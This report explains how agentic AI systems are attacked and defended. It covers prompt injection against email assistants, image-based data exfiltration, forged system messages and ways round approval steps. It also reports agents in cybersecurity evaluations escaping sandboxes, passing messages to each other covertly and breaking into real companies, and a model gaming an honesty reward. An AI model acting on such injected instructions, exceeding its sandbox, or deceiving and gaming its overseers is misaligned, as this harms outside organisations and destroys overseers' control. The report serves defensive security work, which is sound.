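*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 failures and classifies each in two ways. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society. Each failure is also either novel, meaning it occurs only in agents, or existing, meaning it also occurs in other generative systems but matters more in agents.

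Most of the ten novel failures require several agents working together. In one scenario, an attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by vote and instructs them all to vote the same way. In another, which involves no attacker, a company hands its bookkeeping to agents, the supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company knows how to do the accounts. Microsoft later acknowledged that much of this was forecasting. The 17 existing failures were closer to what companies already had. They include wrong permissions and indirect prompt injection, which Bryan and colleagues think may be the most significant failure because it can lead to many others.

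Their case study is an email assistant that decides for itself what to store in its memory. An attacker sent it one email telling it to forward future correspondence about the company's code to an outside address, and the assistant stored the instruction. When ten ordinary emails about code arrived later, it forwarded four of them to the attacker. It had not checked its memory for the other six. The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt to search memory before every reply, and the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

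Ten emails are too few to measure the success rate precisely (four successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 12 to 74 percent), but the explanation for the increase is convincing. A developer could easily add the same line to make the assistant more helpful. The assistant kept handling unrelated emails correctly, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Bryan and colleagues recommend that something outside the assistant approve every new memory. They also want software to set some of the agent's steps in advance, for example by limiting which tools and data it can use in certain circumstances. They warn that such limits take away some of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

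### Three faults in ordinary applications

In October 2025, NVIDIA described the three most significant vulnerabilities its red team had found in dozens of AI applications. All three have fixes that work even when an attacker has fooled the model.

The most serious fault was running code that a model had written. Suppose a user asks for a chart of last month's sales. The application has the model write a short program and passes it to `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker who can influence that text can run his own commands on the server. NVIDIA found that filters between the model and `exec` gave poor protection, because an attacker can disguise the command in several layers. It recommends treating the model's reply as a request and matching it to a short list of permitted functions, such as "draw a bar chart". An application that must run new code should do so in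 a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach the rest of the system.

Another common fault was weak permissions on retrieved documents. Sometimes users could read documents they shouldn't have, because the original folder had the wrong settings, because the application had copied everything using an account with full read access, or because a change in permissions took time to reach the copy. In other cases too many people could add material, as with a mailbox that any stranger can email. NVIDIA admits that this is hard to fix, since the product is meant to summarise the day's email. It suggests letting users exclude outside email or search it separately.

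The last fault was that the chat window loaded images from any address. When a model's reply includes an image, the user's browser fetches it automatically, without a click. An attacker who controls the reply can give an address on his own server and append private text from the conversation to it, and the text then appears in his server's logs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this trick in mid-2023, and NVIDIA was still finding applications vulnerable to it more than two years later. The application can prevent it by loading images only from approved sites.

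An approved list of image sites is a deterministic control, a safeguard that ordinary software enforces outside the model. It checks only the address, so the persuasiveness of the attacker's text makes no difference. System prompts, classifiers and second models that review the first are model-based guardrails, because they depend on a model's judgement.

### Version 2.0 of the taxonomy

Microsoft revised its agent taxonomy in June 2026, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons. First, OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, had come out in January and spread very quickly. An early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related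 software in 2025. Third, companies had started to use agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Fourth, Microsoft's red team had spent a year attacking agents in real use.

The revision adds seven failures:

| Microsoft's name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains plain-language instructions that change what the agent does, with no malicious code |
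| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job turn the agent towards a different goal, while the agent otherwise works normally |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | One agent claims a role or permission it does not have, and the agent that hands out the work does not check |
| Computer use agent visual attack | An agent that reads the screen takes in instructions a person would not notice, such as tiny text |
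| Session context contamination | Material that an attacker plants early in a long session distorts later decisions, though no single step looks wrong |
| MCP / plugin abuse | A connected tool gives the agent instructions through its description or its server, or overrides a trusted tool |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for asking approval, which helps an attacker plan |

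These categories overlap. A poisoned tool description could count as supply chain compromise, plugin abuse or goal hijacking, and two teams could easily classify it differently. The categories are more useful as a checklist of places to attack than as a way to classify attacks. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a case from a report by the network company Cisco, in which a fake package imitated an email integration and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. A team that tested only prompts would not have found it, because the attack did not depend on deceiving a model.

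The disclosure category covers an old problem that matters more with agents. A chatbot that reveals its system prompt mostly embarrasses its owner, but in many of Microsoft's most damaging attacks on agents, the testers first needed to learn how the agent worked, and they often found out by asking.

Microsoft's testers defeated human approval, the step in which a person confirms an agent's action, more consistently than any other safeguard. Microsoft also reports that a year of testing disproved some predictions in the first version, but in its post it does not say which ones or how many tests it ran. Readers can therefore use the post to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often each failure will occur.

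Microsoft sets four tasks for the coming quarter. The first is to list everything each agent depends on, including code, plugins and tool descriptions, and to fix the version of each item so that a supplier cannot change it unnoticed. The second is to have agents prove their identity to one another with cryptographic credentials, which an impostor cannot obtain by claiming to be "the security agent". Microsoft also wants red teams to add the seven new failures to their tests.

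The last task is to examine approval screens as security controls. A request to "tidy up the project files" may cover twelve separate actions, so the software should split it into those actions before asking for approval. The software, not the agent, should also write the description from the actual command, since a deceived agent may describe a harmful action as routine. Irreversible actions should need stronger approval than easily reversed ones.

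### NVIDIA's ranking of controls

A month later, NVIDIA's red team published *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a report on six months of attacks on agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. Most of these agents took instructions through a chat. The report describes four faults that recurred whatever software the agent used.

Some agents held one employee's credentials but had no access control, so any colleague on the company's internal network, or an intruder posing as one, could use the agents. Many could run arbitrary commands. Many could also connect to any internet address, which let the testers copy data out and control the agent's computer directly. The agents could often read passwords and access tokens in plain text, because conventional programs keep such secrets in their working environment. This is reasonable when only the company's own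 code runs there, but unsafe when an outsider can get an agent to print the secrets.

The usual defence NVIDIA encountered was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers got past these defences by claiming to be administrators, leading the agent on in small steps, or asking for something that looked routine. For example, a reviewing model tends to allow software package installations because coding agents do them constantly, but a malicious package can run code during installation.

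NVIDIA lists eight controls in rough order of importance. The right-hand column shows the damage each control can still limit after an attacker deceives the model.

| Control | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Only named, signed-in users may talk to the agent | A stranger on the network cannot give it instructions directly |
| Commands run only in a hardened sandbox that the agent cannot reconfigure | Malicious code stays away from the host computer and other systems |
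| The network blocks outgoing connections except to listed addresses | Code in the sandbox cannot send files to the attacker's server |
| Secrets stay in a separate manager, which issues short-lived tokens | The agent cannot reveal a password it cannot read, and a stolen token soon expires |
| Packages come only from validated sources | The agent cannot install a package from an address the attacker supplies |
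| The agent has only the tools its job requires | The attacker has fewer actions to misuse |
| The agent can store little, and never where another program will run it | The attacker cannot leave a program behind for later |
| The company uses recent models, especially as reviewers | Nothing further, though deceiving the model is harder in the first place |

The controls have to work together. In some tests, the network block stopped the agent from sending secrets to an outside server, so the testers persuaded it to type them into the chat instead. The block still helped because it forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. But only keeping the secrets away from the agent would have prevented it from revealing them in the chat.

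NVIDIA's order of controls suits the agents it tested, most of which took instructions from whoever opened a chat. Access control would be less effective for an email assistant, because the authorised user asks it to open a stranger's message. The network block would also leave a gap, because the assistant must reach the mail server, and an email carrying a stolen file can leave through that approved connection.

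NVIDIA calls these controls "highly effective" when companies configure them properly, but does not say how many agents it tested or how often each control stopped an attack. It also makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, readers can check most of the reasoning themselves, such as the point that a program cannot disclose a password it never receives, so the advice is plausible.

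### What Mandiant found at its clients

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tests other companies' AI systems, so its findings are a useful check on advice that Microsoft and NVIDIA drew largely from their own products. But Mandiant sells these tests, which gives it a commercial reason to recommend them.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) reported that clients often worried about the wrong attacks. One organisation's leaders wanted protection against model theft and training data poisoning, but they had no model of their own because their application sent its questions to an outside provider. The real problems were more often design flaws, such as a chatbot that stored conversations in the browser's history, where someone with access to the user's computer could read or alter them.

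During a test of another client's product, Mandiant changed the user ID in a request and saved a prompt in another user's profile. Every time that user logged in, the agent emailed private data to the testers. The model followed a bad instruction, but an ordinary permission check on the profile would have stopped the testers from saving it there.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a case with the same combination. A bank was preparing to release a chatbot that could change customers' accounts. The user's browser sent the whole conversation back to the server with each new message, and the server did not check whether anyone had altered it. The testers inserted false "system" messages, which the model treated as genuine, and were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also took control of the database server through an old-fashioned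 flaw unrelated to the model.

Daniels and Muneer recommend a cryptographic signature to detect altered conversation history. The server computes a code from the conversation and a secret key, then recomputes it when the conversation comes back. If somebody has changed a word, the codes no longer match. The server should also discard any message from the browser labeled with the system role. More generally, they recommend protecting every stage from incoming data to release, continuing ordinary security testing of all components, and sending the application's logs to the people who watch for attacks.

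Checking each account change against the customer's own permissions would also have helped, because signing the history keeps out forged messages, but a customer could still type something persuasive into the chat.

Mandiant's next report, *AI risk and resilience* (September 2026), describes a real break-in at a software company in which an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once installed, the package stole access tokens, and a worm spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. The attacker then poisoned a package under the company's own official name, and another employee installed that one.

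This case supports NVIDIA's rule about packages, but a company could apply that rule too loosely. Trusting every package under the company's name would have let the last one through. Mandiant recommends checking each package against a list of approved packages and against a cryptographic checksum, which changes if anyone alters the file.

### One hidden instruction, two designs

Suppose the email assistant can now search the mailbox, open attachments, send messages and save notes to memory. The user asks it to summarise the morning's email and answer anything urgent. The stranger's invoice reminder again has a hidden paragraph, this time with instructions to find the latest contract in the mailbox and send it to an address that looks like an accountant's.

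In a design with model-based guardrails only, a classifier reads the email first. The paragraph is polite and sounds like office routine, so the classifier may let it through. Under its system prompt, the assistant should ignore instructions inside emails, but it may treat the request as one of the urgent matters it has to handle. It then searches the mailbox, finds the contract and prepares a message. A second model reviews the message before it goes out, and it may approve because the context includes an invoice, an accountant and a user who wanted urgent email answered. If it does, the contract leaves the company.

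Each guardrail could have stopped this, and usually one would. But if they all judge wrongly, nothing else prevents the message from going out. If the guardrails together stop 99 attempts in 100 and the stranger writes to 10,000 users, he can expect about 100 contracts.

Now suppose the developer adds deterministic controls, and every guardrail fails in the same way. When the application retrieves the stranger's email, ordinary software records that the session contains outside material. From then on, the search tool returns only this morning's messages, so the assistant cannot reach the contract.

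The controls also have to work when the user has asked about the contract and it is already in the session. The assistant can then prepare the message, but the sending tool checks the recipient against a list of people the user has written to before. The supposed accountant is not on the list, so the software holds the message and shows the user the real address and the name of the attachment. The list must not include everyone who has written to her, because the stranger posing as the accountant has done that.

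Other controls block the remaining routes. The memory tool saves nothing from this session without the user's confirmation, so the instruction cannot carry over to a later session. The chat window does not load images from unknown sites. A separate program connects to the mailbox, so the assistant never receives the password. The stranger has completely deceived the model, but the attack has produced only a blocked draft.

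An attacker can still get the assistant to give the user a false summary, which doesn't require any file to leave the mailbox. He can also break into the account of someone the user writes to and use that address. The user may approve the message without looking closely. Even so, the attacker's chances no longer depend mainly on how he words his instructions to the assistant.

### How much to rely on the model

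NVIDIA argues that a company should start with controls like these, because prompts and reviewing models "do not close any of these gaps". David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, makes a more theoretical argument for the same priority.

In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a form that expects something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the name separately so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from one run of text. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable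 deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing the powers it has been given.

David C's argument also weakens Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison of prompt injection with the buffer overflow. Some processors now enforce the difference between data and instructions in memory. If David C is right, prompt injection could become less damaging only if developers limit what a model can do after a successful injection.

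David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger is not allowed to search the user's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to either. David C suggests that a company that cannot accept the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model.

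Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers more choice. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's example is an email agent that reads spam, searches the inbox and sends messages, so it has all three. The developer can remove any one of them. The agent could read only email from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session. It might start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's files.

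The rule is easy to apply early in a design, before anyone has written a prompt. It is weakest where it relies on a source being "trustworthy", because a friend may forward a malicious message or an attacker may take over the friend's account. When a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, usually a person's approval. Microsoft's later testing suggests that this is a weaker safeguard than it seemed in 2025. Meta also warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and says its rule does not replace other layers of defence.

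Other developers put more work into model-based protection, as Google did with Gemini's training and Anthropic with its classifiers, though attackers who adapted could still get through. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies using agents combine instructions that guide the agent's planning, a reviewing model that can flag ambiguous cases, software that enforces the limits, and monitoring for whatever gets through. But OpenAI agrees with NVIDIA on the main point, that a model's advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

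So the disagreement is smaller than NVIDIA's wording suggests. David C also recommends marking outside text as data to make attacks harder, and logging failed tool calls, because an attacker still refining his method will probably cause some. NVIDIA includes better models in its list, though last, and found that the most advanced ones were harder to manipulate. None of these publishers thinks a company can leave the model to protect itself.

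OpenAI and Meta are more willing than NVIDIA to give a model a role in judging cases that are hard to describe in advance. Software can enforce "send nothing to unknown addresses" because it can check an address, but it cannot enforce "send nothing the user would regret", which requires judgement that a model can at least attempt. Meta is studying whether oversight agents could one day take over some of the approvals that people give now, though it still prefers software limits and human approval for now.

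NVIDIA's priority is better for irreversible actions, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. But a limit strict enough to prevent every badly worded reply or poor summary would probably prevent the work as well, so the model's judgement is a more practical safeguard against those mistakes.

### What the limits cost

The safer email assistant is also less useful. It treats a new customer with an urgent question as a stranger, so the reply waits for the user's approval. A user who gets 40 such enquiries a day has 40 drafts to check. The assistant then saves her much less time than she expected, and she may stop reading the drafts carefully. An assistant that could read email only from trusted senders would answer none of these customers.

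Meta expects its rule to fit some of the most popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody there to approve their actions. OpenAI warns that if security measures make legitimate work difficult, employees may turn to tools that their employer has less control over.

It makes sense to start with restrictions that users will hardly notice, such as blocking images from unknown servers in the chat window or keeping the password in a separate program. Limits on reading and sending interfere more with the agent's purpose. OpenAI recommends starting with a narrow task and adding abilities once there is evidence that the limits work. An email assistant could begin by summarising messages and writing drafts, and later gain permission to answer known contacts on its own.

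### Harm within granted permissions

Even a strict limit fails if it allows the harmful action. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test from Mandiant's September report. An internal assistant managed a company's code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. Mandiant's testers told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for their own GitHub account. The assistant copied confidential code and uploaded it to that account. The network block did not stop the upload because GitHub was on the list of approved sites.

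This is an argument for more precise limits, because the list named the site when the company needed to limit the account. Software that allowed uploads only to the company's own GitHub accounts, and ignored any token supplied in conversation, would have blocked the upload. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A firewall detects only a connection to GitHub, so this control belongs in the upload tool, which can check whose account will receive the code.

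More precision would not help in every case. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent pays to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier is approved and the amount is below the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a new contract. OpenAI proposes tying permission to the task as well as to the agent. For example, the payment system could require each payment to reference an approved invoice, which the renewal would not have.

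The $50,000 bill in Help Net Security's headline came from an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved. The agent made more than 15,000 expensive requests in less than an hour, which also disrupted the business's transactions. The requests averaged at most about $3.33 each, and nothing suggests that any single one broke a rule. A spending limit of $500 an hour would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 requests, or in well under a minute at the average rate. The company would then have had to find out whether the agent was faulty or just busy, but that would have cost far less than the bill.

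Monitoring can catch some of the harm that limits allow. Mandiant advises companies to watch for odd sequences of permitted actions, such as an agent reading a database and immediately contacting an outside service. Microsoft likewise found that some attacks on agents look harmless at every step and can be detected only by analysing the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do. An alert may come after the data has left, so monitoring works best with a limit on how much an agent can do before a person has to review its actions.

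## 2026: keeping tests and defences current

A red team tests one version of an application, but developers keep changing it. Suppose the email assistant passes every test on 1 March. A week later, its developer adds a line to the system prompt about paying attention to deadlines, which makes the model more likely to act on the contents of emails. In April, the supplier replaces the model. In May, a colleague connects the customer database, so a successful attack can now expose customer records. Meanwhile, the assistant has been saving notes from incoming mail, some of it from strangers. Even if nobody had changed the product, attackers could have found a new method since 1 March.

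Small changes to a system can make it much less secure. In Microsoft's 2025 case study, adding one line to the system prompt made an attack on an email assistant far more successful. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on an intrusion by its own agents attributes many security gaps to human error, to unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and to engineers who alter a system without realising that it affects security. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* warns that safety logic in the software around a model often relies on how the model behaves, and becomes outdated as models improve. For example, a password in an obscure folder may do no harm until a more persistent model finds it.

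A company can't repeat a six-week exercise like the one on Phi-3 after every change, so it has to decide in advance which changes require which tests.

### A plan for retesting

The plan starts with an inventory, because a team can't notice a change in something it never listed. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) suggests listing everything an agent can see, call, write to or spend, and then asking what the worst thing is that the surrounding software would let it do if it misbehaved tomorrow. For the email assistant, the list would include the model and its version, the system prompt, the filters, the mailbox connection, the memory, and each tool with its permissions.

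Teams should run a new test after a new model, a rewritten system prompt, a new tool or data source, a change in permissions, an incident, or a newly published attack on a similar product. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) recommends adding the safety test for a new tool in the same pull request as the tool. A pull request is a bundle of changes that colleagues review before it joins the product, so they can see at once if the test is missing. Some changes happen without a pull request, such as a supplier's update to a rented model, so teams should also test on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

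Every past finding should become a regression test, an automatic check that an old fault hasn't come back. A new model also needs a fresh search for attacks, because it may resist the old ones but still be vulnerable to adapted versions, as Google found with Gemini.

Live monitoring covers what the tests missed. It must also record enough to reconstruct an incident because, as Microsoft points out, the response team has to reproduce the failure and then check the fix against variants of the original attack. Lorica also suggests measuring how long the company takes to contain an intrusion after detecting it.

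Each repair needs a named owner and a deadline. Microsoft wants the engineers who build an agent to write and run its safety tests and to treat a failure like any other bug, which makes them the owners of the repairs. Microsoft suggests no deadlines, but a company could base them on the severity ratings in Microsoft's old bug bar, for example allowing one day for a critical fault and two weeks for an important one. Engineers will take the deadline more seriously if the company has agreed to switch off the affected tool when they miss it.

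Last, the company needs a way to withdraw access or go back to an earlier version. NVIDIA advises planning for both, and for quarantine. Lorica wants companies to decide beforehand which of these steps software may take by itself and which the security staff may take without asking, since a team that needs three approvals and a meeting to cancel a password may act too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff went back to a saved copy, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

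Rolling back to an earlier version is harder once a product is in use. The developer has to keep the old model, system prompt and filters together, because an old prompt may work badly with a new model. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model. A rollback doesn't recall emails the assistant has already sent, and it leaves the notes in the assistant's memory, including any an attacker planted, unless somebody clears them.

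### The email assistant gets a calendar

Suppose the developer moves the email assistant to a newer model and gives it a calendar tool that can read events, create them and send invitations. The new model may respond differently to everything it reads, and the calendar tool gives strangers another way to put text in front of it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists calendar invitations among the places where an agent may encounter hidden instructions, and Google hid instructions in them when it tested Gemini.

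The calendar also gives an attacker another way to get information out, because an invitation can carry text to anyone. This changes what some of the old results are worth:

| Old result | Does it still count? | What to test now |
|---|---|---|
| The chat window loads images only from approved sites | Yes, if that code is unchanged | Run the existing automatic test |
| The assistant never receives the mailbox password | Yes, for the mailbox | Whether the calendar connection also keeps its password away from the model |
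| The sending tool holds messages to unknown recipients | For email only | Whether the calendar tool holds invitations to unknown recipients |
| Software restricts the session after the assistant reads outside email | For email only | Whether reading an outsider's invitation has the same effect |
| The input classifier catches 95 percent of a set of malicious emails | For those emails only | How many malicious invitations it catches |
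| Hidden instructions fooled the assistant in 2 of 100 attempts | No | The same attacks on the new model, then new attacks |
| The assistant refused 3 percent of harmless requests | No | The same requests, plus ordinary calendar requests |

Test results for deterministic controls still hold when the model changes, because the software blocks an unknown recipient whatever the model outputs, but they may not hold when the assistant gains a new tool. Even a recipient check that works perfectly may not protect the contract if the assistant can paste the contract's text into a meeting description and invite the supposed accountant.

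Results that depend on the model's judgement no longer apply once the model is replaced, but the attacks remain useful. If the same 100 attempts now produce no failures, the team shouldn't conclude that the new model is safer, because a model that still failed 2 percent of the time would have about a 13 percent chance of passing all 100.

Making the two changes separately is sensible. If the developer tests the new model before adding the calendar, any failure in that test must come from the model. Some attacks will appear only once both changes are in place. For instance, a stranger's email might plant a note in the assistant's memory, and a calendar invitation a week later might contain an instruction to follow it. If that attack works and the repair will take a month, the company can release the new model now and give the assistant read-only access to the calendar until the repair is ready.

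### Tests that run with every change

Microsoft's AI Red Team released two free tools in May 2026 to make this routine. Microsoft was already using both internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

RAMPART builds on PyRIT, which security researchers use to look for unknown faults in finished systems, but it is meant for engineers to use during development. The engineer writes a scenario as an ordinary Python test and connects it to the agent with a short piece of code. RAMPART then supplies the attack, runs the interaction and checks what the agent did, including which tools it called and what changed as a result. For the email assistant, the test could put a malicious invitation in the calendar, ask for a summary of the week and fail if the assistant invites anyone. The tests can run automatically on every code change and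 block any change that fails. Microsoft says that RAMPART's coverage is most mature for indirect prompt injection, so a company concerned about something else, such as how a chatbot replies to people in distress, would have to write more of the tests itself.

An agent may behave differently each time, so engineers can run a test repeatedly and set the percentage of runs that must pass. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. That would be a poor standard for anything irreversible, since an assistant could pass while sending a contract to a stranger in one run out of five. A test of a deterministic control should require a 100 percent pass rate.

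The number of runs also affects how often a test gives the wrong result. With ten runs and a pass mark of eight, a version that is safe 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of passing, and one that is safe 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of failing. A company with 50 such tests would see three or four false alarms with every change, and its engineers might start to ignore them. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 80, the weaker version would pass only about 2 percent of the time and the better one would almost never fail, but each test would cost ten times as much.

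Clarity helps developers examine design decisions before they write any code. Microsoft built it because the most expensive safety failures the company sees usually go back to a design mistake, such as giving an agent a tool without working through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the mistake, most of the product has been built. With Clarity, developers first answer questions about what they are trying to achieve. The tool then uses several AI models to identify possible failures from different angles, including security and human error, and the developers sort through the results. It saves the problem, the chosen solution, the possible failures and the reasons for each decision as text files next to the code. If the problem statement later changes, Clarity prompts the developers to review the documents that depend on it. For example, a developer who adds a calendar to an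 email assistant would get a reminder that the failure analysis had covered only email.

This partly meets Majumdar and colleagues' demand that red teams question a product's purpose from the first planning meeting, although a tool that developers run themselves is a weaker check than an outsider with the authority to object. Microsoft published no figures on how many faults either tool had caught or how much work it had saved. Anyone can inspect the features, but the evidence for their benefits is Microsoft's own claims and software engineers' general experience with automatic tests.

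### Models as attackers

Regression tests don't find new attacks, and human testers are slow and expensive. OpenAI has automated part of the search for new attacks on Atlas, its web browser, whose built-in agent can read pages, click and type for the user.

In its December 2025 post, OpenAI describes an attacking model that it trained by reinforcement learning, the method Perez and colleagues used on their red model in 2022. The attacker writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce in response. The attacker uses this output to revise the instruction, and repeats the process several times before settling on a final attack. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, which gives the internal attacker an advantage over them.

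While the 2022 model looked for a single offensive reply, OpenAI's attacker can lead an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red teaming campaign nor in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the safeguards around it and shipped the update to all Atlas users. OpenAI is the only source for these results. It gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version resists attacks in general or mainly the ones in its training. Google's experience with Gemini is a reason to suspect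 the latter. OpenAI also doesn't say how varied the attacks were, which matters because the 2022 model kept returning to one theme. The company expects repeated rounds to "materially reduce real-world risk over time", but it also expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection.

A company that rents its model can't retrain it this way, but it can still automate the attacks. Microsoft offers an AI Red Teaming Agent, in public preview, that runs PyRIT's attacks against models and agents in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

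In Google's *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) proposes that red teams build an agent that imitates criminals who use AI to break into a company's network. Defenders can then find out whether they can tell a malicious agent from the agents their colleagues use, whether their alarms are fast enough, and whether a response has to wait for a person's approval.

Fabian advises building the agent one piece at a time. In one exercise, the team might automate reconnaissance, in which an attacker maps the network. The next exercise might cover the first break-in, and a later one the movement from one computer to another. Each piece becomes a separate subagent, and an orchestrator eventually joins them into a complete attack. The team gets something useful from each exercise even if it never finishes the whole agent.

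Nearly all of this is advice or forecast. Fabian expects a team to have a robust system after "a handful of operations", but he describes no such system and gives no results. He also predicts that within six to 12 months open-weight models will match the hacking abilities that the best commercial models had in August 2026. He admits there is little concrete information yet on what criminals are building. The approach is still reasonable, because automating reconnaissance saves a team work whether or not the forecast comes true.

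### Agents that left the test

Before Fabian's post appeared, agents under test had broken into real companies' systems. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer usually switches off the safeguards that would stop a model from hacking, to find out how much the model can do. Preventing real attacks then depends on keeping the test separate from the outside world.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. But agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks.

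The isolation failed because the sandboxes, which had no direct internet connection, could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. Agents in runs that should have been separate also used this service to leave each other messages, sharing discoveries and stolen passwords.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the monitors covered much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations. The evaluations also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the system prompt and surrounding software from those products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than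 100. This suggests that the bare test setup contributed a great deal to the incident, though a closed sandbox is still necessary even when models are less likely to attack.

The response is the most troubling part, because there were warnings for weeks. In late May, an OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. The next day, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known route and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but within about a day agents were back on the internet by another route.

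The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that agents had been communicating with one another, although colleagues had seen it in May. They repaired the immediate fault, but nobody seems to have tested the repair against a new attack before the evaluations restarted. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs after another alarm on 19 July, 22 days after the June alarm, and connected the runs to the break-in the next day.

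The evaluation encouraged the behaviour because agents that couldn't succeed within the rules kept looking for a way round them. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. There is little independent evidence on this point. The outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes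 the warnings in May and June, the decision to let the run continue, and the six days before the next alarm.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems.

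These models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data.

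Nobody was watching the runs live, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either. When Anthropic found the first signs on 23 July, it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the affected organisations four days later.

In a follow-up published in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in a set of records that the first review had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This found the same four cases and no others as serious. The second search was much more thorough, but it relied on an automatic filter and the judgement of one of Anthropic's own models.

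Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had stressed operational mistakes and said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they believed they were in a simulation. For the follow-up, researchers restarted one model, Mythos 5, from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuit of the task.

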